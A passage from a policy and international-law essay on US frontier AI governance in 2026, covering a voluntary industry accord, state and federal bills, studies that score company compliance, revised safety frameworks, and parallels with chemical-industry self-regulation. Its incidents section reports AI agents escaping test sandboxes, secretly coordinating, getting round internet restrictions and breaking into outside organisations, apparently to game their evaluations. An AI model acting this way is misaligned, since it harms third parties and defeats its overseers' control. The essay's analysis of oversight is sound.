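
The signers also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and added that "over time" it might make sense to turn the steps into law. They said they were committed to the steps whether or not anyone required them.

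The first layer of the Accord is an important improvement on the 2023 list because it covers training, when a model can already do damage. The red-teaming promised in 2023 covered only major public releases. The clause on unintended access comes close to a promise about loss of control, and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) connects it to reports by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had reached beyond their test environments. The outside audit is also new, since none of the eight commitments of 2023 required a company to hire an auditor.

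However, the Accord has no penalty for a company that breaks it, and no one can use it to stop a release. It also sets no threshold at which a company must hold back a model, whereas the Seoul commitments asked each company to set its own. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord names no government-appointed auditor and no common method of testing, so each company can choose who examines it and, until the signers agree on standards, by what tests. The four layers send every report to the company's own board and none to the government or the public, so a neighbouring state might never hear of a serious fault that an auditor found.

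Joint standards could narrow some of these gaps, but *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, warns that regular meetings to agree on them may raise antitrust concerns. It adds that plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged co-ordination to slow development. A law requiring the standards would give the companies a better defence than a voluntary agreement does.

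Trump told reporters that the Accord was "morally binding". On 4 October he announced a Super Intelligence Force to co-ordinate federal policy, under four officials including Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson. The force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027.

The Accord itself contained no dates. Members of the administration's AI task force agreed some with the six companies on 3 December, according to a White House statement that CNA (2026) carried:

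| Date | What the companies agreed |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team and hire the external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting the internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have the independent board committee meet to review compliance |

These dates make the Accord easier to check, because anyone can ask on 1 January whether a company has an auditor. But they cover only whether the controls exist, not how good they are. The board review is only an aim, and it is due the same day as the minimum standards, so directors may meet before there is much compliance to review.

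### The administration's reasons and the critics' answers

The administration has repeatedly explained its approach, mostly in terms of economic strength. The June order attributes US leadership in AI to the industry's talent and to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". The accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), contrasts Biden's "top-down regulatory approach" with working "hand-in-hand with American industry". The fact sheet describes the December 2025 order as protection from an "inconsistent and costly compliance regime" of differing state laws. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president also praised the preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them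 on the day of the Accord.

Trump also offered a reason to trust the companies, saying "They understand that they have to self-police," as quoted in AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The same report includes responses from three academics. Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the University of Southern California, said that the Accord was meant to balance regulation with the freedom that innovation needs, including innovation in safety. His colleague Robin Jia doubted that self-policing deserved so much faith, pointing to the recent hacking incidents, whose consequences he expected to grow as models improved. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks, because the public bears the consequences of the developers' decisions.

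Pascal's objection is the strongest of these, because it applies even to companies that sincerely want to be careful. A developer can find it cheaper to skip a test when most of the damage would fall on others. The administration's reasons do not answer this objection. A preference for partnership explains why officials would like voluntary measures to work, but it is not evidence that they do.

The complaint about differing state laws is stronger, because a developer that must satisfy dozens of legislatures may spend its safety staff's time on paperwork. But this supports a single national law, and for most of 2025 and 2026 the administration opposed state rules without offering a federal one. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said that state lawmakers had been a "backstop" while Congress stalled.

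The argument about the race with China is harder to dismiss. If an American rule slowed American companies and a less careful rival took the lead, the world could end up in more danger. The size of that risk depends on the rule. The reporting duties of 2023 required companies to tell the government about tests they had already run, which would hardly have made them lose the race, whereas a licence that took a year to obtain might have. The administration gave up both the reporting duties and the possibility of more burdensome rules such as licensing.

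None of the official reasons mentions people in other countries, to whom the duty to prevent harm is owed.

### What the law still requires

American developers are subject to some binding law. Federal criminal law forbids breaking into computers, and the June order told the Attorney General to prioritize cases in which people use AI to do it. This helps against a criminal who sends an agent to steal data, but it is poorly suited to loss of control. The main offences require someone to have acted knowingly or intentionally, and a developer whose agent escapes by accident may not have intended any break-in.

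The rules written for frontier developers come from three states. California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. It holds large frontier developers to their own published frameworks and requires them to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. The law covers public releases and some of a developer's internal use of its models. In October 2026, California added laws that set up a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring.

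New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and developers must register from November 2026 (WXXI News, 2026, *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce*; Mondaq, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*). It also requires safety frameworks and incident reports, but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois goes further than either by requiring safety audits, which are only a promise under the Accord.

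California cannot reject a weak framework or veto a model. But it can demand information from developers about their safety incidents and penalise them for withholding it, a power that Washington gave up in January 2025.

### Whether states can meet the nation's duty

The duty to prevent harm binds the United States and not California, but Californian law can count toward meeting it because international law treats a federation as a single state. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility attribute to a country the conduct of all its organs, including those of its territorial units. The International Court of Justice applied this principle in 1999, when it ordered the United States to do everything it could to prevent Arizona from executing Walter LaGrand, a German citizen, while Germany's case was pending. The court said that Arizona's governor had to act in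 line with the country's international undertakings. Arizona executed LaGrand the same day, and in 2001 the court held the United States responsible for not doing enough to prevent the execution.

The United States is responsible for wrongful acts by a state such as Arizona, so California's laws should also count toward meeting its duty. The climate opinions require a "national system" of legislation and enforcement, but that phrase doesn't require a federal country to legislate at the national level. The United States could therefore argue that it has binding rules for frontier AI in California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters.

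This may be the best legal defence open to the United States, though the administration would find it awkward to use after opposing such laws for a year. It is also limited, because a state can regulate only companies with some connection to it, and a developer could train and use a model elsewhere without much connection to California, New York or Illinois. State officials are responsible to their own voters, have no part in foreign affairs and lack the NSA's classified tests. The federal government is currently better able to find out what a model can do, while the states have the power to compel developers, and no law requires them to combine these abilities.

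If Congress replaced the state laws with an equally strong federal law, people abroad would lose no protection and might gain some, because the law would cover the whole country. But the defence would weaken if the federal government blocked the state laws and left only the Accord, because the United States would have removed the enforceable part of its own system. It could not blame its constitution, since a country may not use domestic law to excuse a breach of international law, as the *Alabama* tribunal had in effect told Britain. It would also struggle to argue that binding rules were impractical when developers had already been complying with them.

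A government may still repeal a law without breaching its duty if what remains is adequate care. Overriding SB 53 would not in itself breach the duty, but it would make a breach easier to prove. The White House's letter about Utah is a weaker example, because Utah had no such law and its senators made the decision. A foreign government could still cite the letter as evidence that federal officials had knowingly discouraged a precaution.

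### Congress after the November elections

Congress is considering several bills that would restore federal duties and go well beyond the 2023 reporting rules. The bills differ on who could stop a model and what would happen to the state laws.

| Proposal | What developers would have to do | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (House) | Report incidents, undergo independent audits, assess safety continuously | The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict development, deployment or internal use that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk" |
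| AI Kill Switch Act (House) | Keep the ability to shut their systems down, report covered incidents within 15 days | The Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident |
| Senate draft | Design products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks | The government could block the release of certain models, and the company could challenge the decision in court |

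The FRONTIER Act grew out of a draft that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published in June. It defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue would have had to explain how they managed such risks from internal use of their models, including the risk of a model circumventing oversight. Violations would have carried penalties of up to $1 million a day.

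The draft would also have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, including the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. Carson said this would turn the existing minimum "into a federal ceiling", and 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against it. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would still bar states from imposing new duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would override only weaker state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may proceed without Obernolte, who has not accepted the changes.

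The AI Kill Switch Act addresses loss of control most directly. Lieu and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that agents built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A company that defied an emergency order would pay up to $20 million a day. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers only systems offered to third parties, and only incidents outside structured testing. The Hugging Face breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill might not have covered it.

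Less is known about the Senate draft, which would also override state laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), drawing on Reuters, reported in mid-September that no text had appeared and that the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz were negotiating the draft with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar.

The elections of 3 November gave Democrats control of both houses from January 2027. Lau and colleagues put the Democratic majorities at 259 to 173 or more in the House and 56 to 44 or more in the Senate. In one exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). House Democrats then elected Lieu to their fourth-ranking post. He wants his bill passed before the old Congress ends on 3 January, but it is still in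 committee.

Even these large majorities cannot make law without Republican help. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, which means at least four Republicans. President Trump could veto a bill, and overriding him would take two-thirds of each house, or about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate if everyone voted. Cruz, Thune, Obernolte and Moran have all worked on bills or drafts with compulsory powers, so some Republican support is likely. But Republicans have tended to want federal law to override state laws in return, and Lieu has said he would reject a bill that bars states from setting stricter standards than the federal ones.

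State legislatures may act sooner. Democrats won full control of six more states in November and now hold 30 governorships. Trahan's revised outline would let any of those states pass a frontier law stricter than the federal one, but the FRONTIER Act as introduced would bar them from imposing new duties on subjects the federal law covers.

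## How far AI companies have kept their commitments

Federal policy in the United States depends mostly on developers' consent, so people in other countries are protected largely by what developers choose to do. Researchers have scored companies' published documents to try to find out whether the companies keep their promises. The events of 2026 are a harder test of those promises, because companies had to decide what to do after their own models had broken into other organisations' computers.

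### Scores for the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the sixteen companies that had signed the 2023 commitments by July 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the wording of the commitments. One indicator, for example, is whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. A company earned a point if documents it had published by 31 December 2024 showed that it met the indicator. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed in 75.6 per cent of cases and settled the rest with their colleagues.

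The average score was 53.3 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83.3 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 per cent, and Apple came last with 13.3 per cent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74.4 per cent and the other ten companies 40.7 per cent. These totals conceal large differences between commitments:

| Commitment | Average score | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Making AI-generated sound and images recognisable | 92% | Many companies got full marks because they make neither |
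| Sharing information about risks | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements to share non-public information with the US government |
| Red-teaming | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic tested for every danger on the list |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% | At least ten companies scored zero |

The paper gives two average scores for protecting model weights. The difference equals the effect of giving Palantir, a data-analysis company, full marks instead of none, and the paper contains both scores for Palantir. Weight protection was the weakest area on either average. Companies therefore did worst on several of the promises that matter most for catastrophic risk, and best on labelling images.

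A company that scored zero in this study may still have kept its commitment, because a zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons not to disclose how it protects its model weights. The method can also overstate compliance, because a company's own description of its work was enough to earn a point. Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The scores also don't measure whether the commitments led companies to do anything they would not have done anyway.

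The study also could not test whether companies would keep a promise to hold back a dangerous model, the kind of promise a neighbouring state would care about most, because the White House list did not include one. The study does show that, at the end of 2024, an outsider could confirm only about half of what the companies had told the president they would do. Wang and colleagues recommend more precise commitments and regular public reports on how companies meet them.

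### Grades for the safety frameworks

Under the Seoul commitments, companies agreed to say when they would hold a model back. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the non-profit SaferAI assessed the twelve frameworks that companies had published, using 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent and Cohere lowest with 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent.

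Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But they also calculated that a company that adopted the best practices already found across the twelve frameworks would score 54 per cent, three times the median. So lack of knowledge does not explain most of the gap between the typical company's score and what is already feasible.

The newest ratings are in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. The institute collected public documents and companies' survey answers up to 3 June 2026, and seven reviewers graded nine companies in six areas. On a scale where an A is worth 4, Anthropic scored 2.66 overall, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received failing grades. The institute gave Anthropic a B- in the area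 that covers safety frameworks but only a D+ for preparing for existential risks, and no company did better in that area.

These grades depend more on judgment than Wang and colleagues' scores do. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute kept the individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell how far the reviewers disagreed. The institute also campaigns, and in 2023 it organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. A low grade does not necessarily mean that a company broke a promise, because the index also covers matters on which the company made none. As eWeek notes, the grades do not certify how safely any model performs in use.

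The index does identify one plain failure. Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, still had no safety framework about sixteen months after the Seoul deadline.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Companies can also change a promise before they have to keep it. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a dangerous threshold. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the report's message is that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have replaced it with anything durable.

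Anthropic's change attracted the most attention because its framework was the first and other companies had copied it. The original version, as PC Gamer quotes it, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety measures fall behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the framework as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February, omits that description.

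Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep its existing protections against misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons. It moved the stronger measures, including security that could stop most state-backed thieves, to its recommendations for the industry, and says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

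An appendix sets out when Anthropic still promises to wait. Suppose it trains a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one, which is roughly its definition of a "highly capable" model, and it cannot yet make a strong argument that the model is safe. What happens next depends on its competitors:

- If there is clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model, Anthropic will delay for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
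- If there is strong evidence that every rival with such a model has good safeguards, Anthropic will delay until its own are at least as good.
- If a rival is close behind and has poor safeguards, Anthropic makes no promise to delay.

A neighbouring state has most reason to fear the last case, because two companies may then be racing without adequate protection. Anthropic may still decide to wait, but no commitment would require it to.

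### Anthropic's reasons and the replies to them

Anthropic's main reason is that catastrophic risk depends on what all the developers do. If it stopped while less careful companies went on, those companies would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose the chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. In the post announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons:

- **The thresholds turned out to be ambiguous.** Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but this did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial did not settle the question either, and more powerful models were available by the time such trials finished.
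- **Governments moved slowly.** Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade them to act, but policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.
- **Some safeguards are beyond any single company.** Anthropic cited research by the think tank RAND which found that protecting model weights from the most capable states is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies.

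In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund give another reason for the revision, which Anthropic has also used. A company that must pause when it reaches a threshold has an incentive not to admit reaching it. They disliked the revision at first but became more positive, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause. They also point out that the earlier pledge already had an exception. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" caused by a reckless rival. The next version let it lower its safeguards whenever a competitor passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent protection.

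Williams and Freund conclude that it is better to be honest about constraints than to retain a commitment that the company will not follow. This is a reasonable defence of Anthropic's candour, and a government can plan better if it knows which promises depend on competitors. But the argument does little to justify relying on such promises, since it implies that the earlier pledge was never as firm as many people believed. The blogger thezvi is harsher, arguing in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic has given up on firm barriers and will rely on arguments that it finds reasonable.

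Version 3.0 did add some ways for outsiders to check on Anthropic. The company will publish a roadmap of safety goals and, every three to six months, a risk report that also covers some models it uses only internally. About once a year, a third party will check whether Anthropic followed its own procedures. Outside experts must review a risk report only if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers could not judge the risk. Anthropic decides whether each condition is met. In most cases, its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision on whether to go ahead.

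Anthropic also judges its own progress on the roadmap. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that it completed a goal in October, almost three months early. It had built an automated system for finding ways around its models' safeguards and compared the results with those of outsiders in its reward programme. That is useful work, but Anthropic chose the goal, ran the comparison and decided that it had succeeded.

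OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions are stricter than a right to match a competitor's weaker safeguards without explanation, but OpenAI alone decides whether it has met them.

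If several companies have such clauses, the least careful developer can affect the standards of the others. Anthropic accepts this, and Version 3.0 of its framework states that the best way to carry out its recommendations is probably governance by third parties that decide whether every frontier developer's safety arguments are adequate. The first company to write a frontier safety framework therefore does not think frameworks can keep the industry's risk low without outside enforcement.

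### The incidents of 2026

In the most serious known incident, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026 while OpenAI was evaluating their hacking ability. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI discovered four days later, on 20 July, that its agents were probably responsible. It said so publicly the next day.

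Outsiders learned much more in late August, when OpenAI published its report and METR published an independent one. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI believed it had isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation would score them. No one had told them to attack Hugging Face, which makes the incident a small example of loss of control.

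Anthropic took longer to disclose its incidents. On 30 July it announced that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The public learned of the earliest breach from the company, at least three months after it happened. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

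OpenAI's agents also probed US government websites during the summer, which the company disclosed in late September, according to the Associated Press. On 20 September an agent in a training exercise got round its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*, a Turkish report, adds that users' images leaked as a result. OpenAI reported this incident within about five days, faster than its earlier disclosures, although by then it was under much closer public scrutiny.

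Google and Meta have also reported that models under test did things their developers had not foreseen or had forbidden, according to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA*. Some of the four companies' models reached the internet and broke into sites, so far without significant consequences.

It is hard to find a promise that these companies clearly broke. These incidents took place in training and testing, which the White House promise on red-teaming did not cover. The Seoul commitments cover an escape from a test only if the developer's own framework does. Neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments give developers a deadline for telling victims, governments or the public about an incident. The Accord's clause on unintended access to technical systems would apply, but the companies signed the Accord after these incidents.

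The companies' own frameworks had gaps in the same areas. Williams and Freund observe that version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy dropped earlier references to cyber operations, which the company had been assessing but never made a formal category. OpenAI has written a separate Frontier Governance Framework to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The company's announcement lists loss of control among the risks covered, but the framework applies to models OpenAI has released externally and only "in some cases" to those it uses internally.

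A developer could therefore score well for compliance and still run a test that ended in a break-in at another organisation. Even a promise that covered the behaviour directly might be one the company could not keep, because a company can promise to monitor its models but cannot yet honestly promise that they will behave. When OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, the company said that current models did not yet fully reflect it, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

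### Pauses and withheld models

The companies' defenders can point to OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face attack. Heath (2026) reported on 18 August, in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, that OpenAI had paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety. The pause covered training meant to prepare its latest models for release and lasted two weeks, while its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI had also begun to rewrite its Preparedness Framework and that its new monitoring used about 20 per cent extra computing power. Computing power is a frontier developer's scarcest resource, so OpenAI gave up something valuable.

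After the September incidents, OpenAI went further and paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, apart from some exempted work. It said that it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. No regulator had ordered either step. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, says that the company now trains frontier models without live internet access and uses teams of its own models to look for ways out of the test environment.

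Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November. It paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the early training of its next model from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It also plans to wait 14 days before using a newly trained model in research on its successors. According to Tahiti Infos, Anthropic has already moved dozens of employees to safety work and will move more than a hundred others. It will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said no security incident prompted the decision.

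Anthropic's pause is better evidence for voluntary commitments than OpenAI's pauses, because Anthropic apparently acted before something went wrong with its next model. It is hard to know how much the delay cost. Amodei called the holdups in launching models costly, but *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company's shares rose on the news, less than two weeks after their stock market debut. The rise suggests that investors did not see a short pause as a serious threat, though one rise in a share price proves little. OpenAI's motives in September were also mixed. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was discussing a possible voluntary pause with rival developers, the company was so short of computing power that it had stopped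 accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan.

The pauses may still have been sincere, since a company can have several reasons to do the right thing. A government that wants less risk need not care which reason mattered most, but it needs to know whether the company would also pause when doing so was expensive. The 2026 pauses are weak evidence of that, because they lasted weeks or a few months and the main rivals were slowing down too.

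### Outside evaluators and calls for binding rules

In September Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's, and Altman promised to match this. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) reports that Anthropic had started working with them by November. Embedded evaluators answer one of the main objections to the scoring studies, because they can see what a company does as well as what it publishes. If a test went wrong, they could also report it before a victim noticed. But they work there at the company's invitation, and their access to information does not give them the power to stop a training run.

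Amodei believes that good conduct spreads through what he calls a "Race to the Top". Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them, and he says those companies then become much more interested in it. Some evidence supports him. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published frameworks within months of Anthropic's, and California and New York later wrote similar requirements into law. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replies that Anthropic can set an example at the front only by also racing towards more powerful AI, which encourages others to do the same. Anthropic's influence could also lower standards, since Williams and Freund warned that other companies might cite its revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

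Amodei no longer relies on example alone. His November essay proposes a law with five elements:

1. compulsory risk assessments, which according to Scripps News would include models used only inside a company;
2. testing and auditing by government agencies or other outsiders;
3. embedded evaluators;
4. speed limits to stop AI systems from improving their successors without human involvement;
5. control over the pace of frontier development.

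OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation in September, as Reuters reported. A few hours after Amodei's November essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report drawing on TechCrunch, says the proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would have. OpenAI wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist admits that perplexity is hard to compare between companies, and outsiders cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published.

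AI companies' calls for regulation weaken the case for relying on promises alone, even if some are self-interested or insincere. A developer that asks for a common rule because it fears losing ground to careless rivals is implying that competition would make its own promises hard to keep. Established companies may also favour regulation because it burdens smaller competitors, or may see little risk in supporting laws they do not expect Congress to pass. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that the public statements of leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match their companies' positions on legislation.

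### Deciding to stop without an outside trigger

During the pauses of 2026, no rule or public authority required AI companies to stop after a defined event, so each company chose when to stop, what its pause covered and when it would end. OpenAI first acted after its agents had attacked another organisation, and it paused more broadly after more of its agents had crossed their boundaries. Acting only afterwards was tolerable in both cases because the damage was limited, but the duty to prevent harm matters most where a single failure could be irreversible.

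Voluntary thresholds did have some effect before anyone was hurt, as safety frameworks intend. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra would reach its "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks, and it paused internal work on the model wherever that work did not meet stronger controls, according to Reuters. On 1 September OpenAI classified Astra as Critical, and two days later it began releasing the model with its most dangerous abilities restricted. The safeguards may have been good enough, but OpenAI made that judgment itself, and it wanted to sell the model.

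OpenAI has internal safety checks, but they depend on the company. In its account of how it met earlier promises, OpenAI (2025) said that a committee of its board could delay a release until safety concerns were resolved. Its November 2026 post says that safety decisions "may be reviewed" with an internal advisory group. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override that group. The institute also found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without senior executives' agreement.

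OpenAI complained about the lack of an outside rule. According to InfoCom, it said that pausing had put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it didn't know whether other developers applied comparable standards. A careful company in that position has to guess how long it can wait without falling too far behind. Foreign governments know even less, since Webtekno reported at the end of November that it was still unclear whether OpenAI's September pause was over, and none of the commitments OpenAI has signed requires it to announce when it resumes training.

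## What self-regulation has achieved in other dangerous industries

Frontier developers have made formal safety promises only since 2023, too short a time to show how well such promises last. Other dangerous industries have regulated themselves for much longer. Chemical manufacturers promised to pollute less and run safer plants, nuclear utilities agreed to inspect one another, and Swiss businesses had several years to cut their carbon emissions before the government taxed them. Some of these schemes achieved almost nothing that researchers could measure, and the most successful one was backed by a public authority.

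### Responsible Care after Bhopal

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The following year the Canadian chemical industry launched Responsible Care, a voluntary programme on health, safety and the environment. The main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted it at the end of the decade. By 2000 the chemical industries of 45 countries had a version of it, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop.

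The chemical companies wanted to rescue their reputation. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent between 1980 and 1990. People who lived more than a few miles from a plant did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so a careless firm's accident also hurt the reputation of careful firms. Trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public distrusts in this way, according to Nash, who compared several of them.

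Every member of the association had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes listed areas to work on, but each company chose its own targets. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying by how much. Each year, companies assessed their own progress and sent the association the results, signed by their chief executives. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so when King and Lenox wrote. Frontier safety frameworks leave much the same choices to AI developers.

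### Members compared with non-members

King and Lenox tested whether the programme reduced pollution, using ten years of data on 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 firms. The data came from the reports of toxic chemical releases that American law has required factories to file since 1987. Between 130 and 160 of the firms were members, and they owned about a third of the plants.

King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of rubbing alcohol. Because bigger plants usually emit more, they also estimated, for each branch of the industry in each year, how much a plant with a given number of workers would normally emit. A plant that released 13 units when plants its size usually released 10 was dirtier than expected. The researchers could then see whether members' plants improved faster than other companies' plants.

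King and Lenox studied Responsible Care, the US chemical industry's voluntary programme. Companies that joined already polluted more than others in the same branch, and in the main comparison they then improved more slowly than non-members. A stricter test, which removes fixed differences between firms, found no significant effect. That test can only detect an effect in firms that joined or left during the period, so it can't tell us much about the founding members. King and Lenox were cautious about claiming that the programme made companies worse, but more confident that it had not helped.

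The chemical industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the ten years studied. After 1990, companies outside Responsible Care began to improve faster than before, while members kept to their old pace. This may be because campaigners and officials turned their attention to non-members. King and Lenox also worried that members might have reported their emissions more honestly at the start, which would have made them look dirtier by comparison. Emissions are only one of the things Responsible Care was meant to improve.

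They suggest the result was poor because membership could act as a "smoke screen". A company with bad habits gains more from joining than a good one does, because membership makes them look alike, and once it has joined it has less reason to change. Economists call the first problem adverse selection and the second moral hazard. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, adds free riding, because one firm's failure harms the whole industry and not just that firm. Gunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, a report for Australia's Criminology Research Council, had already criticised Responsible Care for similar collective action problems.

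### Adding outside certification

The programme required members to make their safety and environmental policies public. In 1992 a campaign group tested whether they did by telephoning 192 of their plants with nine questions. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that 58 per cent responded, and that 17 per cent of those, or about 19 plants, answered every question. The association introduced reviews by industry peers in 1996. When the campaigners repeated the test in 1998, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to share the required information.

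In 2002 the association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, decided to require every member to obtain certification from an independent body. The rule took effect in 2005, and members had to renew their certificates every three years. King and Lenox had hoped for this remedy, and the industry cited its reforms when the Duke Chronicle reported on Lenox's work in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

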